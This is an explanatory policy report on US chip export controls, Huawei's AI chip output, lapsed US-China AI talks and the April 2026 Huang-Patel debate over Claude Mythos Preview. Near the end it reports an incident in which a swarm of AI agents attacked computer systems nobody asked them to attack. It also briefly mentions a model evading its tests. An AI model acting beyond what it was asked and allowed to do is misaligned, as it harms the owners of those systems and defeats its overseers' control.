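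There is no good count of the chips that Chinese companies rent, only an upper limit. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 20 million chips sold and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent chips out, and the capacity set aside for American AI laboratories. This leaves about 9 million chips that anyone could rent, of which Chinese companies use an unknown share.

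Training a large model requires many chips in one place, so their concentration also matters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It bases the estimate on how much memory Huawei can get. It expects about 750,000 of the chips to be the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. Another 430,000 will be the older 910C, using foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in during 2025. The remaining 320,000 will be the 950DT, a second version of the 950, and a quarter of those will also depend on smuggled memory.

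By speed score, a Huawei 950 is worth about half an H100 and a 910C about 0.8 of one, so Huawei's 2026 output would be about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 23 million that year. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range. The total of 1.5 million Huawei chips matches what The Wall Street Journal reported of the company's own expectations, though the split between models is less certain. The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, arguing that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures. If the increase is measured from Huawei's 2026 output, the claim would be true only if Nvidia shipped more than seven times as much in 2027 as in 2026.

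Memory, rather than processors, is what limits Huawei for now, and it is where the effect of the controls is easiest to see. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, the part of a model's work that needs the least memory speed, and reserved its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT. On Epoch's numbers, chips with foreign HBM will provide more than two fifths of the computing power Huawei makes in 2026, and its stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone by the end of the year.

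Chinese factories are learning to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 over the same period. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output of computing power could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

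### How many Huawei chips replace 1,000 H200s

Comparing single chips can make the gap between American and Chinese chips look small. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second. Huawei's 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its memory delivers 3.2 terabytes. Both versions of Huawei's 950 perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT's delivers 4.

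| Huawei chip | Number needed to match speed | Number needed to match memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1,270 | 1,500 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,980 | 3,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,980 | 1,200 |

Training depends mostly on speed, while writing answers depends mostly on memory. A company that wants to match the H200s at both needs the larger number in each row, so it would have to buy 1,500 of the 910C.

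It would also use more electricity. Huawei sells the 910C in a system of 384 chips that draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip, including links and other equipment. Nvidia's standard server of eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. The 1,500 Huawei chips would therefore draw 2.2 megawatts, and the H200s 1.3. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would cost about $640,000 a year, which is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars the chips would cost. A country with plenty of power could easily supply the extra 0.9 megawatts.

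More electricity would not give China the extra chips, though. To match the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation, China would need 4.5 million 910Cs, more than ten times the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. A developer with too few chips can run them for longer, but the work then takes more time. Using more chips also requires more coordination, which leaves more of them waiting for data, and extra electricity does not solve this.

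These rated speeds also overstate how well Huawei's chips compare, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. If a 910C did only 80% as much useful work as an H200 relative to its rated speed, the 1,270 chips in the table would become about 1,580. The H200 is also an old design. Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Huawei's 950, so replacing 1,000 B300s would take 6,750 Huawei chips.

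### What happened to Chinese models

The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed since the controls began. *US vs China*, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, puts the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The recent figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The earlier range seems to come from other tests, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Epoch AI, using many tests, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023.

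Neither measure captures everything that matters for security. Arena's voters mostly judge answers to everyday questions, so their votes do not show which model is better at breaking into a network. Both also leave out models that a company keeps to itself, as Anthropic was doing with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the real American lead was probably larger than the published one. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) placed the United States ahead in the most advanced models and in putting advanced chips to use, while crediting China with deep engineering talent and cheap models.

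A narrowing gap counts against the hope that chip controls would steadily widen the American lead. It is weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would have come with unlimited chips. A follower also has advantages that chip controls don't remove, since it can copy published methods, skip experiments that others have shown to fail, and train its model on a leading model's answers.

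Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models and attributed this to having used less computing power for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American computing power was ten to a hundred times greater. He said his team used most of its computing power to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on the next generation. Executives who want more chips have a reason to complain, but a company gains little by admitting in a technical report that its product is worse.

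Their choice of hardware supports the same conclusion. According to the data company WireScreen, only two of 22 notable models built in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, and the rest used Nvidia's. *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, from Tom's Hardware, found that Chinese chips were becoming competitive for running models but not yet for training them.

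### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei customers it could never have won from Nvidia, and the sales figures are consistent with this. Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips in 2024 and is on course to make 1.5 million in 2026, when it expects about $12 billion in revenue from them. Chinese suppliers provided 41% of the AI server chips shipped in China in 2025, according to WireScreen. Tom's Hardware reported that the research firm TrendForce expected them to take about half of the high-end market in 2026.

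Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and American sanctions cut Huawei off from its main manufacturer in 2020. But the controls, and the fear that Washington might tighten them, gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to accept worse chips. That change may be hard to undo, because a company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if Washington relaxes the rules.

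The limits on manufacturing machines, by contrast, hold back Chinese chipmakers. Because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, Epoch AI expects it to fit only about half as many transistors per unit of area as Taiwan's TSMC until at least 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's. Much of the early growth also relied on foreign parts. When engineers took apart a Huawei 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei has gained a protected market but cannot yet meet its demand, and a larger Chinese chip industry does not necessarily mean more computing power for Chinese AI.

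### Delay and fewer copies

A shortage of chips mostly delays AI development. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). About seven times as much of it is located in the United States as in China. If China's stock grew as fast as the world's, it would reach the present American total in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. Chinese models trail American ones by less than that because their developers partly compensate in other ways. Epoch AI found that China's share of computing power had fallen by the end of 2025, and the delay could lengthen if it keeps falling.

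Chip limits can delay China's access to a capability but cannot prevent it for good. Better methods steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given level, and China accumulates more chips in the meantime. Theft or open release of a model can end the delay overnight. The value of the delay depends on how Americans use it. In seven months, they could repair many of the software flaws that a new model can find.

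The limit on running copies can outlast the delay, though how tight it is depends on the task. If a server with eight H100s could run 50 of the million AI hackers that Patel imagined, running them all at once would take 160,000 H100s, about 6% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. If the model were so large, or reasoned for so long, that a server could run only five, it would take 1.6 million, or 57%. Huang's claim that China already has enough compute would be right in the first case, but in the second China would have to divert more than half its chips from other uses.

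## Official talks lapse and unofficial ones continue, 2025 and 2026

On 15 April 2026, Jensen Huang called research dialogue with China "glaringly missing". American and Chinese officials had by then gone 23 months without a session on AI, but scholars, former officials and nonprofit researchers from the two countries had kept meeting unofficially. Officials from Anthropic attended one of these meetings that month. Huang's description therefore fits official contact much better than unofficial contact.

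### Why the official channel lapsed

Jake Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing in late August 2024 to hold a second session, as Lim reported in *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* (2024). The Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, pointed to the same plan. But President Biden had less than five months left in office, and the session never took place. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described the Geneva meeting as "still the only one so far".

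Chinese reluctance had slowed the talks even under Biden. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that the single sentence on nuclear weapons adopted in Lima took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China could not accept it without publicly disagreeing with Russia. If Sullivan's timing is right, the governments were already negotiating by November 2023, five months before the Brookings-Tsinghua group published its version of the principle. His account also shows that officials can negotiate about AI without a formal session, so the lack of sessions does not prove they never raised the subject.

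After January 2025, the main obstacle to official talks was in Washington. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes the change in US policy. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office. In February his administration refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and in June it renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July a national plan directed agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council. A government with these aims had little reason to discuss shared rules with Beijing, and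 the official talks it inherited had produced what Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called modest results.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* offers another explanation, that the channel ended mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, rather than an institution with both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. This helps explain why nobody inside the US government kept the talks going when the leadership changed. It does not explain why the new leaders didn't restart them. Until May 2026, the wish to talk was missing. That month the Trump administration agreed to new talks, although neither country had built the missing institutions, and gave a leading role to Treasury Secretary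 Scott Bessent, whose department had seldom dealt with AI.

The governments were in contact throughout this period, but about trade. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they agreed on a one-year trade truce, and no arrangement on AI followed. According to Asia Society, Beijing preferred to work on AI through the United Nations and bodies of its own, and Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

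Some Chinese experts wanted official talks to resume even before the United States offered them. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival at Davos in January 2026, and that Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich a month later. Neither spoke for the government, and as late as 7 May the foreign ministry said it had no information when a reporter asked who would lead the Chinese side in new talks.

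### Who kept meeting

Most participants in the unofficial meetings did not build AI models.

| Meeting | Participants | Staff of companies that develop AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy dialogue, Beijing, October 2025 | Former officials, scholars, investors, consultants, chip and trade associations | None listed |
| US-China Hong Kong Forum, second half of 2025 | Speakers from universities, business and foundations | Kai-Fu Lee, founder of China's 01.AI |
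| Safe AI Forum visits, Beijing and Shanghai, March 2026 | Scholars, nonprofit researchers, experts from state-linked institutes, the founder of a start-up that evaluates models | None listed |
| Carnegie Endowment meeting, Singapore, April 2026 | Included a Chinese think tank | Anthropic officials |
| Track 1.5 dialogue, Beijing, August 2026 | Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks, with the Asia Society and other Americans | None named |

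The most detailed proposals came from a group that deals mainly with trade and technology policy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth meeting of their Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy from 28 to 31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the Americans. The *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which the National Committee published, recommends that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. This goes further than a limit on the uses of AI, because it would rule out such attacks whatever tools the attacker used. Governments would also find it harder to accept than the 2015 pledge on commercial theft, because it would forbid operations that armed forces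 may want available in a war.

The group wanted official talks on AI safety to focus on testing. It thought the two countries could make their methods compatible enough for each to interpret the other's results, though it did not expect them to adopt a single standard. Even the vocabulary is an obstacle, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The group also proposed promoting red lines for AI through the UN, sharing work on training data, and doing joint research in fields it considered less sensitive, including health care, biotechnology and green technology. Biotechnology is a questionable choice. Singer, who organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, warns against sharing the specialised biological knowledge that developers put into their models, because it could help someone make a weapon.

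The group also recommended a high-level dialogue on loss of control, made up of "leading labs and AI safety experts" and protected from disputes between the governments. Huang called for something similar six months later. The group's members, who included Xiao Qian of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, presumably thought that no adequate dialogue of this kind existed.

The group expected US chip restrictions to continue. It asked both governments to replace broad restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking machines with permits for uses that do not affect national security. It also suggested a joint technical body to clarify the criteria for licences and set up a process for taking companies off control lists. Washington moved partway toward these proposals when it eased the H200 rules in January 2026, but Nvidia had already been lobbying for that change, so there is no reason to credit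 the group.

The Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, studied the narrower problem of how two rivals could design an agreement on AI and check that both were keeping it. Its researchers visited Tsinghua University on 6 March 2026, according to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute that received them. Four days later they met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai for a workshop of nearly twenty people, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026). Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the forum, compared three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Other speakers compared how the two countries regulate AI companions and AI-generated content. The hosts reported a "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions" but did not say what the actions were.

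The Hong Kong forum consisted of public speeches and panels, so it offered less chance to test ideas in private. Chen and Chen, in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector*, report that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua named military AI as possible common ground but said tension between the two countries made cooperation "logically difficult". Christopher Nixon Cox of the Richard Nixon Foundation proposed keeping AI out of the development of biological weapons. Kai-Fu Lee represented a Chinese AI company, but Chen and Chen mention no American developer.

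The Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026 was the third since 2023. Serving Chinese officials took part, and the agenda included AI along with trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The governments had already agreed to talk directly by then, so the meeting is weak evidence of what talks were available in April.

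### Anthropic in Singapore

The meeting in Singapore is the clearest exception to Huang's claim. The Carnegie Endowment hosted the closed-door meeting in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials there for access to the model, and they refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that the news alarmed the White House National Security Council. US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

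The request may have had an innocent purpose. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess the safety of a system without access to it, as Asia Society notes, and Washington tends to hear this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The company has no good way to tell a safety researcher from an intelligence officer, since both would make the same request. The episode probably also made other American companies more cautious about attending. Some politicians in Washington already expected talks to help China steal technology. When the governments agreed to official talks in May, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor he thought they would probably involve "intellectual property theft".

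### Whom the new Chinese bodies speak for

American scientists and officials who want to discuss safety with China have had more obvious counterparts since February 2025. That month, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris summit. The United States, Britain and other countries had already formed a network of national AI safety institutes that initially excluded China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). CnAISDA gave China an organization that could seek to join that network.

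*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes China's AI safety institute as a coalition whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. It is not an agency like CAISI and does not test models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* found that it had no secretariat or executive body, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

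Sources disagree on how far the association speaks for the Chinese state. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* calls it China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support credible, but the exact relationship unclear. They suspect that Beijing backs it more to take part in international discussions than out of worry about catastrophe. Two of the association's members have direct government ties, and one of them, a research centre on industrial development, is under the industry ministry.

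The association's members probably have more influence than authority. China's foreign ministry has little technical expertise and relies on outside advisers, including the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, where Fu Ying is honorary dean. An American who persuades Xue or Fu may influence the diplomats who will write China's position. But Asia Society points out that none of these experts can negotiate for the government, and that the foreign ministry cannot direct the security, military and industrial agencies that any serious agreement would affect.

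The association also cannot compel Chinese companies. In July 2025 it reissued voluntary safety commitments by Chinese developers, but DeepSeek did not join, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. None of the Chinese companies that signed earlier international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in February 2025 under the scientist Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is another possible partner for American researchers. China organised its experts for international contact just as the US government lost interest in it. Asia Society judged that, by the middle of 2026, US officials had not seriously engaged with any part of this community.

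### Papers, visas and what staff may say

Scientists can also learn from each other without a formal dialogue, and could compare at least some safety results without meeting or requesting access. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. It has also developed its own tests for extreme risks. According to Singer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's.

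A China Focus essay argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while official cooperation collapsed. Its best example is the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of priorities for safety research with 88 signatories from 11 countries. But the essay relies on meetings, joint statements and a glossary rather than a count of joint papers, and its author had worked at the Fudan centre that helped organise the March workshop. The evidence shows that contact survived, but it is less certain that it grew. The joint papers that Bucknall and colleagues counted do not settle this, because a paper published in 2025 may come from a partnership formed years earlier.

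Travel has become harder. The Digital Economy group asked the United States to avoid "unjustified visa denials" and to make it easier for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors to get conference visas. This suggests that refusals were disrupting scientific exchange, though the group didn't say how many there were. Chon reported in *Nvidia’s Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference* (2025) that the number of Chinese students at American universities had fallen by more than 25% since its peak in 2019–2020. That figure covers every subject, so the fall among AI students may be larger or smaller.

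At the October 2025 conference that Chon covered, Huang said repeatedly that half of the world's AI researchers come from China. That figure describes where researchers are from, so it doesn't show how many Chinese-born researchers American laboratories employ. Those laboratories have long recruited from China, and a smaller intake of students now probably means they will have fewer Chinese-born researchers in a few years. These researchers can explain to Americans how Chinese research works and whom to approach there. But they are bound by confidentiality as employees, and their working in California does not put a company there in touch with one in Hangzhou.

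American law limits what participants in the unofficial talks may say. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. Published research is generally exempt, so a scientist can present a paper in Shanghai but may need a licence to discuss unpublished details of a controlled technology. The US government has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Talking to the academy's staff is not illegal in itself, but company lawyers will be wary of it.

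On 12 June 2026, two months after Huang's interview, the government used these powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered even some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The order restricted use of the models, not discussion of them, but a company whose own engineers have been barred from using a model is unlikely to let them discuss the model's weaknesses with visitors from Beijing.

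Despite these limits, the two sides can discuss some useful subjects. Singer suggests that they compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They could do this without revealing the prompts that make a model disclose sensitive data. Staff would need to know in advance what they may share, and Singer wants the US government to work that out with the companies.

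### What was missing in April 2026

Scientists still shared safety findings through publications and meetings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Contact was weaker between the companies that build the most capable models. The large Chinese technology companies were absent when OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, and the only Chinese participant identified in accounts of the Singapore meeting came from a think tank. An Anthropic engineer who found a new way for a model to evade its tests would have had no regular way to warn an engineer at DeepSeek without publishing the method for everyone.

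Experts were also drafting limits on the use of AI. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had proposals on nuclear command, and the Digital Economy group had one on cyberattacks. Governments had not yet taken up either group's proposals.

Only official dialogue had stopped altogether. The two governments had no forum for turning such a draft into a commitment and no agreed line for reporting an accident with an AI system. More meetings between researchers would not have provided either. Huang identified this gap better when he said he wanted the two sides to agree on what not to use AI for than when he complained about research dialogue.

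## The April 2026 argument for dialogue over chip limits, and the replies

Huang called for dialogue when Patel asked him about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, eight days before the interview. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In the few weeks before the announcement, the company had used it to find thousands of software flaws unknown to the programs' developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

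Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated tests had run a flawed line of code in the video program FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws together to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

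Anthropic gave early access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix as many software flaws as possible before anyone else built a similar model, which it expected soon. None of the eleven partners was Chinese, although fixes to free software such as Linux also protect the Chinese companies that use it.

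Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it. He said he had not made up his mind about selling chips to China and was playing devil's advocate.

### Huang's argument

Huang's reply can be set out in four steps:

1. China already has enough computing power for a model like Mythos, because Anthropic trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly ordinary hardware.
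2. Chinese developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. AI work divides well among many chips, and China has abundant energy and fully powered data centres standing empty.
3. Americans have come to treat China as an adversary, and as a result the two countries' AI researchers do not talk to each other.
4. The safest course is therefore probably research dialogue, and an attempt to agree on what not to use AI for.

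These premises do not establish the conclusion. If China has enough computing power, chip limits can only delay its access to such a model, and if researchers are not talking, dialogue is a remedy that nobody has fully tried. But Beijing might still refuse a limit on how it uses AI, or accept one and break it, and Huang offered no evidence on either point.

Huang's claim about Mythos is plausible but hard to check. He gave no figure, and he could have learned little from Nvidia's own sales because, as Patel had pointed out earlier in the interview, Anthropic relies mostly on chips from Google and Amazon. If ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right, Chinese companies together probably had enough chips for one such training run, but it is less clear that any one of them had enough in one place.

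Huang was careless with quantities. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, he answered "millions", while Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips in 2025 is 800,000. He also said the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, but Epoch's figures suggest it has about seven times as much as China. These exaggerations make China's supply look ample and the American lead look safe, and Huang needed both impressions for his argument.

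He had a stronger case when he called the chip something China "can make themselves", but China's ability to make it also depends on American policy. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* points out that Chinese factories need foreign machines to produce even their present small output, and that Washington could further restrict the sale and servicing of those machines. In ChinaTalk's view, the debate about selling finished chips has distracted attention from them. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend the machine controls from listed companies to all of China, cover the servicing of machines already installed there, and press allies to do the same.

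Huang also made a business argument. He described AI as an industry with several layers, from energy at the bottom to applications at the top, and complained that the limits sacrifice the chip layer to protect the companies that make models. He argued that if the limits push Chinese developers onto Huawei's hardware, their free models will run best on it, and countries that adopt the models may buy Chinese chips too. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei first.

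Patel doubted that customers would be locked in, because American laboratories already run their models on several kinds of chip. ChinaTalk adds that among the American companies in Huang's layers, only Nvidia and its competitor AMD gain from selling AI chips to China. Even if Huang is right about the market, his argument has little to do with dialogue, because it would also support selling chips to a China that refused to discuss AI.

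### Where Patel's objections bite

In the first step of his argument, Huang treats computing power as a threshold that China has already crossed. Patel replied that every additional chip helps, because it allows a better model or more copies of one. He also used two of Huang's points against him. He argued that China's large number of AI researchers makes extra chips more worrying, because computing power makes those researchers productive. And if China has energy to spare, chips are its constraint, so each chip it imports adds directly to what it can run. Huang also claims that clever methods can replace hardware, but ChinaTalk argues that researchers need computing power to discover those methods.

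Huang did not really dispute this. He asked Patel to admit in return that every additional sale is good for the American technology industry. That may be true, and it is a reason to accept the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

Patel's second objection was about time. He argued that American laboratories had reached this level first because they had more computing power, and that this lead let Anthropic hold its model back while American companies repaired their software. There is some evidence that the head start was useful. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April with the model's help than in all of 2025. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company shifted its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repaired software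 installed, which suggests that a month was not nearly enough.

His third objection was that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. An invented example shows how the damage depends on both the number of copies and the length of the lead. Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 flaws that a model like Mythos can find, and defenders with early access repair 200 a month. If a rival gets a similar model after five months, no flaws remain. If it gets one after two months, 600 remain, and the defenders need three more months to repair them. A rival with only enough copies to exploit 50 flaws a month could exploit at most 150 in that time. One with ten times as many copies could exploit as many as 500 in the first month.

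Step 1 of Huang's argument could therefore be true and the limits could still be worth having.

ChinaTalk, which agrees with Patel about the number of copies, also thinks cyberattacks are overhyped. It expects armed forces to respond to models like Mythos by disconnecting important networks from the internet and using hardwired communications, so the first to get such a model would soon lose the advantage. If so, a Chinese lead would be less frightening in the long run, but the first few months would matter more because an attacker could do the most harm then, and a short delay might cover much of that period.

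### "There's no guarantee either way"

Huang replied that if the next few years were critical, it was even more important that the world's AI models run on American technology. Patel asked how that would stop China from launching attacks with a model as capable as Mythos. Huang said there was "no guarantee either way."

Huang was conceding that China could attack American software with a model that ran on Nvidia's chips, and suggesting that withholding the chips would not guarantee safety. Both points are correct, but Patel had not asked for a guarantee. He answered that if Americans had the capability early, they could prepare. Huang then asked why one layer of the industry should lose an entire market to benefit another.

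Patel later asked Huang directly to acknowledge that selling computing power to China had a potential downside. Huang replied instead that not selling would mean losing the world's second-largest market. He came closer to acknowledging a downside elsewhere in the conversation. He agreed it would be "not good" if China reached the next Mythos first on Nvidia hardware, and said of the chips, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

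Patel also accused Huang of contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were far better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang answered that customers who can't buy the better product will take the one they can get, and that Nvidia's chips were better mainly because they were easier to program. This answer removes the contradiction but weakens his case, because a chip that is easier to program saves researchers' time, so Chinese AI would still advance faster with it.

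Huang's preferred policy was more moderate than some of his language. He said nobody was proposing to ship everything to China at all times, and that the United States should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them. The practical dispute was therefore about how many older chips, such as the H200, China should get. His claim that China already had plenty does not help to decide that number.

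### What Huang stood to gain

Huang was arguing for a policy that would have made him richer. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), he owned about 3.61% of Nvidia, then worth roughly $4 trillion, which makes his stake worth about $144 billion. Every 1% that Chinese sales added to Nvidia's value would have been worth about $1.4 billion to him. This is a good reason to distrust claims that rest only on his word, such as how little computing power Mythos needed, but not the parts of his argument that other people can check.

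Anthropic, on the other side, has an interest in chip limits because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic and Nvidia also depend on each other. The Star reported that Nvidia was investing $10 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to take up to a gigawatt of computing capacity from Nvidia.

Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026, amid unproven allegations that he had a personal relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. China's government called the spying claim unsubstantiated, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Neither the allegations nor the resignation shows whether Huang's argument is sound.

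### The case from people with no chips to sell

In mid-2025, almost a year before the interview, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* made a stronger case that the absence of talks was the greater danger. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work, will gain a decisive advantage over the rest. As companies approach AGI, neither government will be sure how close the other is. One of them might attack the other's data centres, by hacking or by force, to avoid coming second. Beijing might even move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American developers use. The essay concludes that without dialogue the potential for misunderstanding grows, "becoming the primary risk around AI development".

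Unlike Huang, the essay explains how a lack of contact could lead to disaster. But dialogue would remove only part of this danger. If Beijing wrongly believed that an American company was months away from AGI, a credible denial could prevent a war. But if the belief was correct, an honest conversation would confirm Beijing's fears, and the United States could not easily prove that it would not abuse its advantage, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

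The Cairo Review essay is weaker on the military value of Chinese AI. It describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces, but civilian companies can still sell to the military. Anthropic's paper reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. According to ChinaTalk, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have found Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware.

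Another argument for dialogue is that people could lose control of an AI system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe. Neither government would want such a catastrophe, whichever country the agents came from. Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that such incidents made it urgent to discuss loss of control with China. It accepted that the lack of trust might make this look like "a fool's errand" and did not expect a treaty, but thought it would be more foolish not to try.

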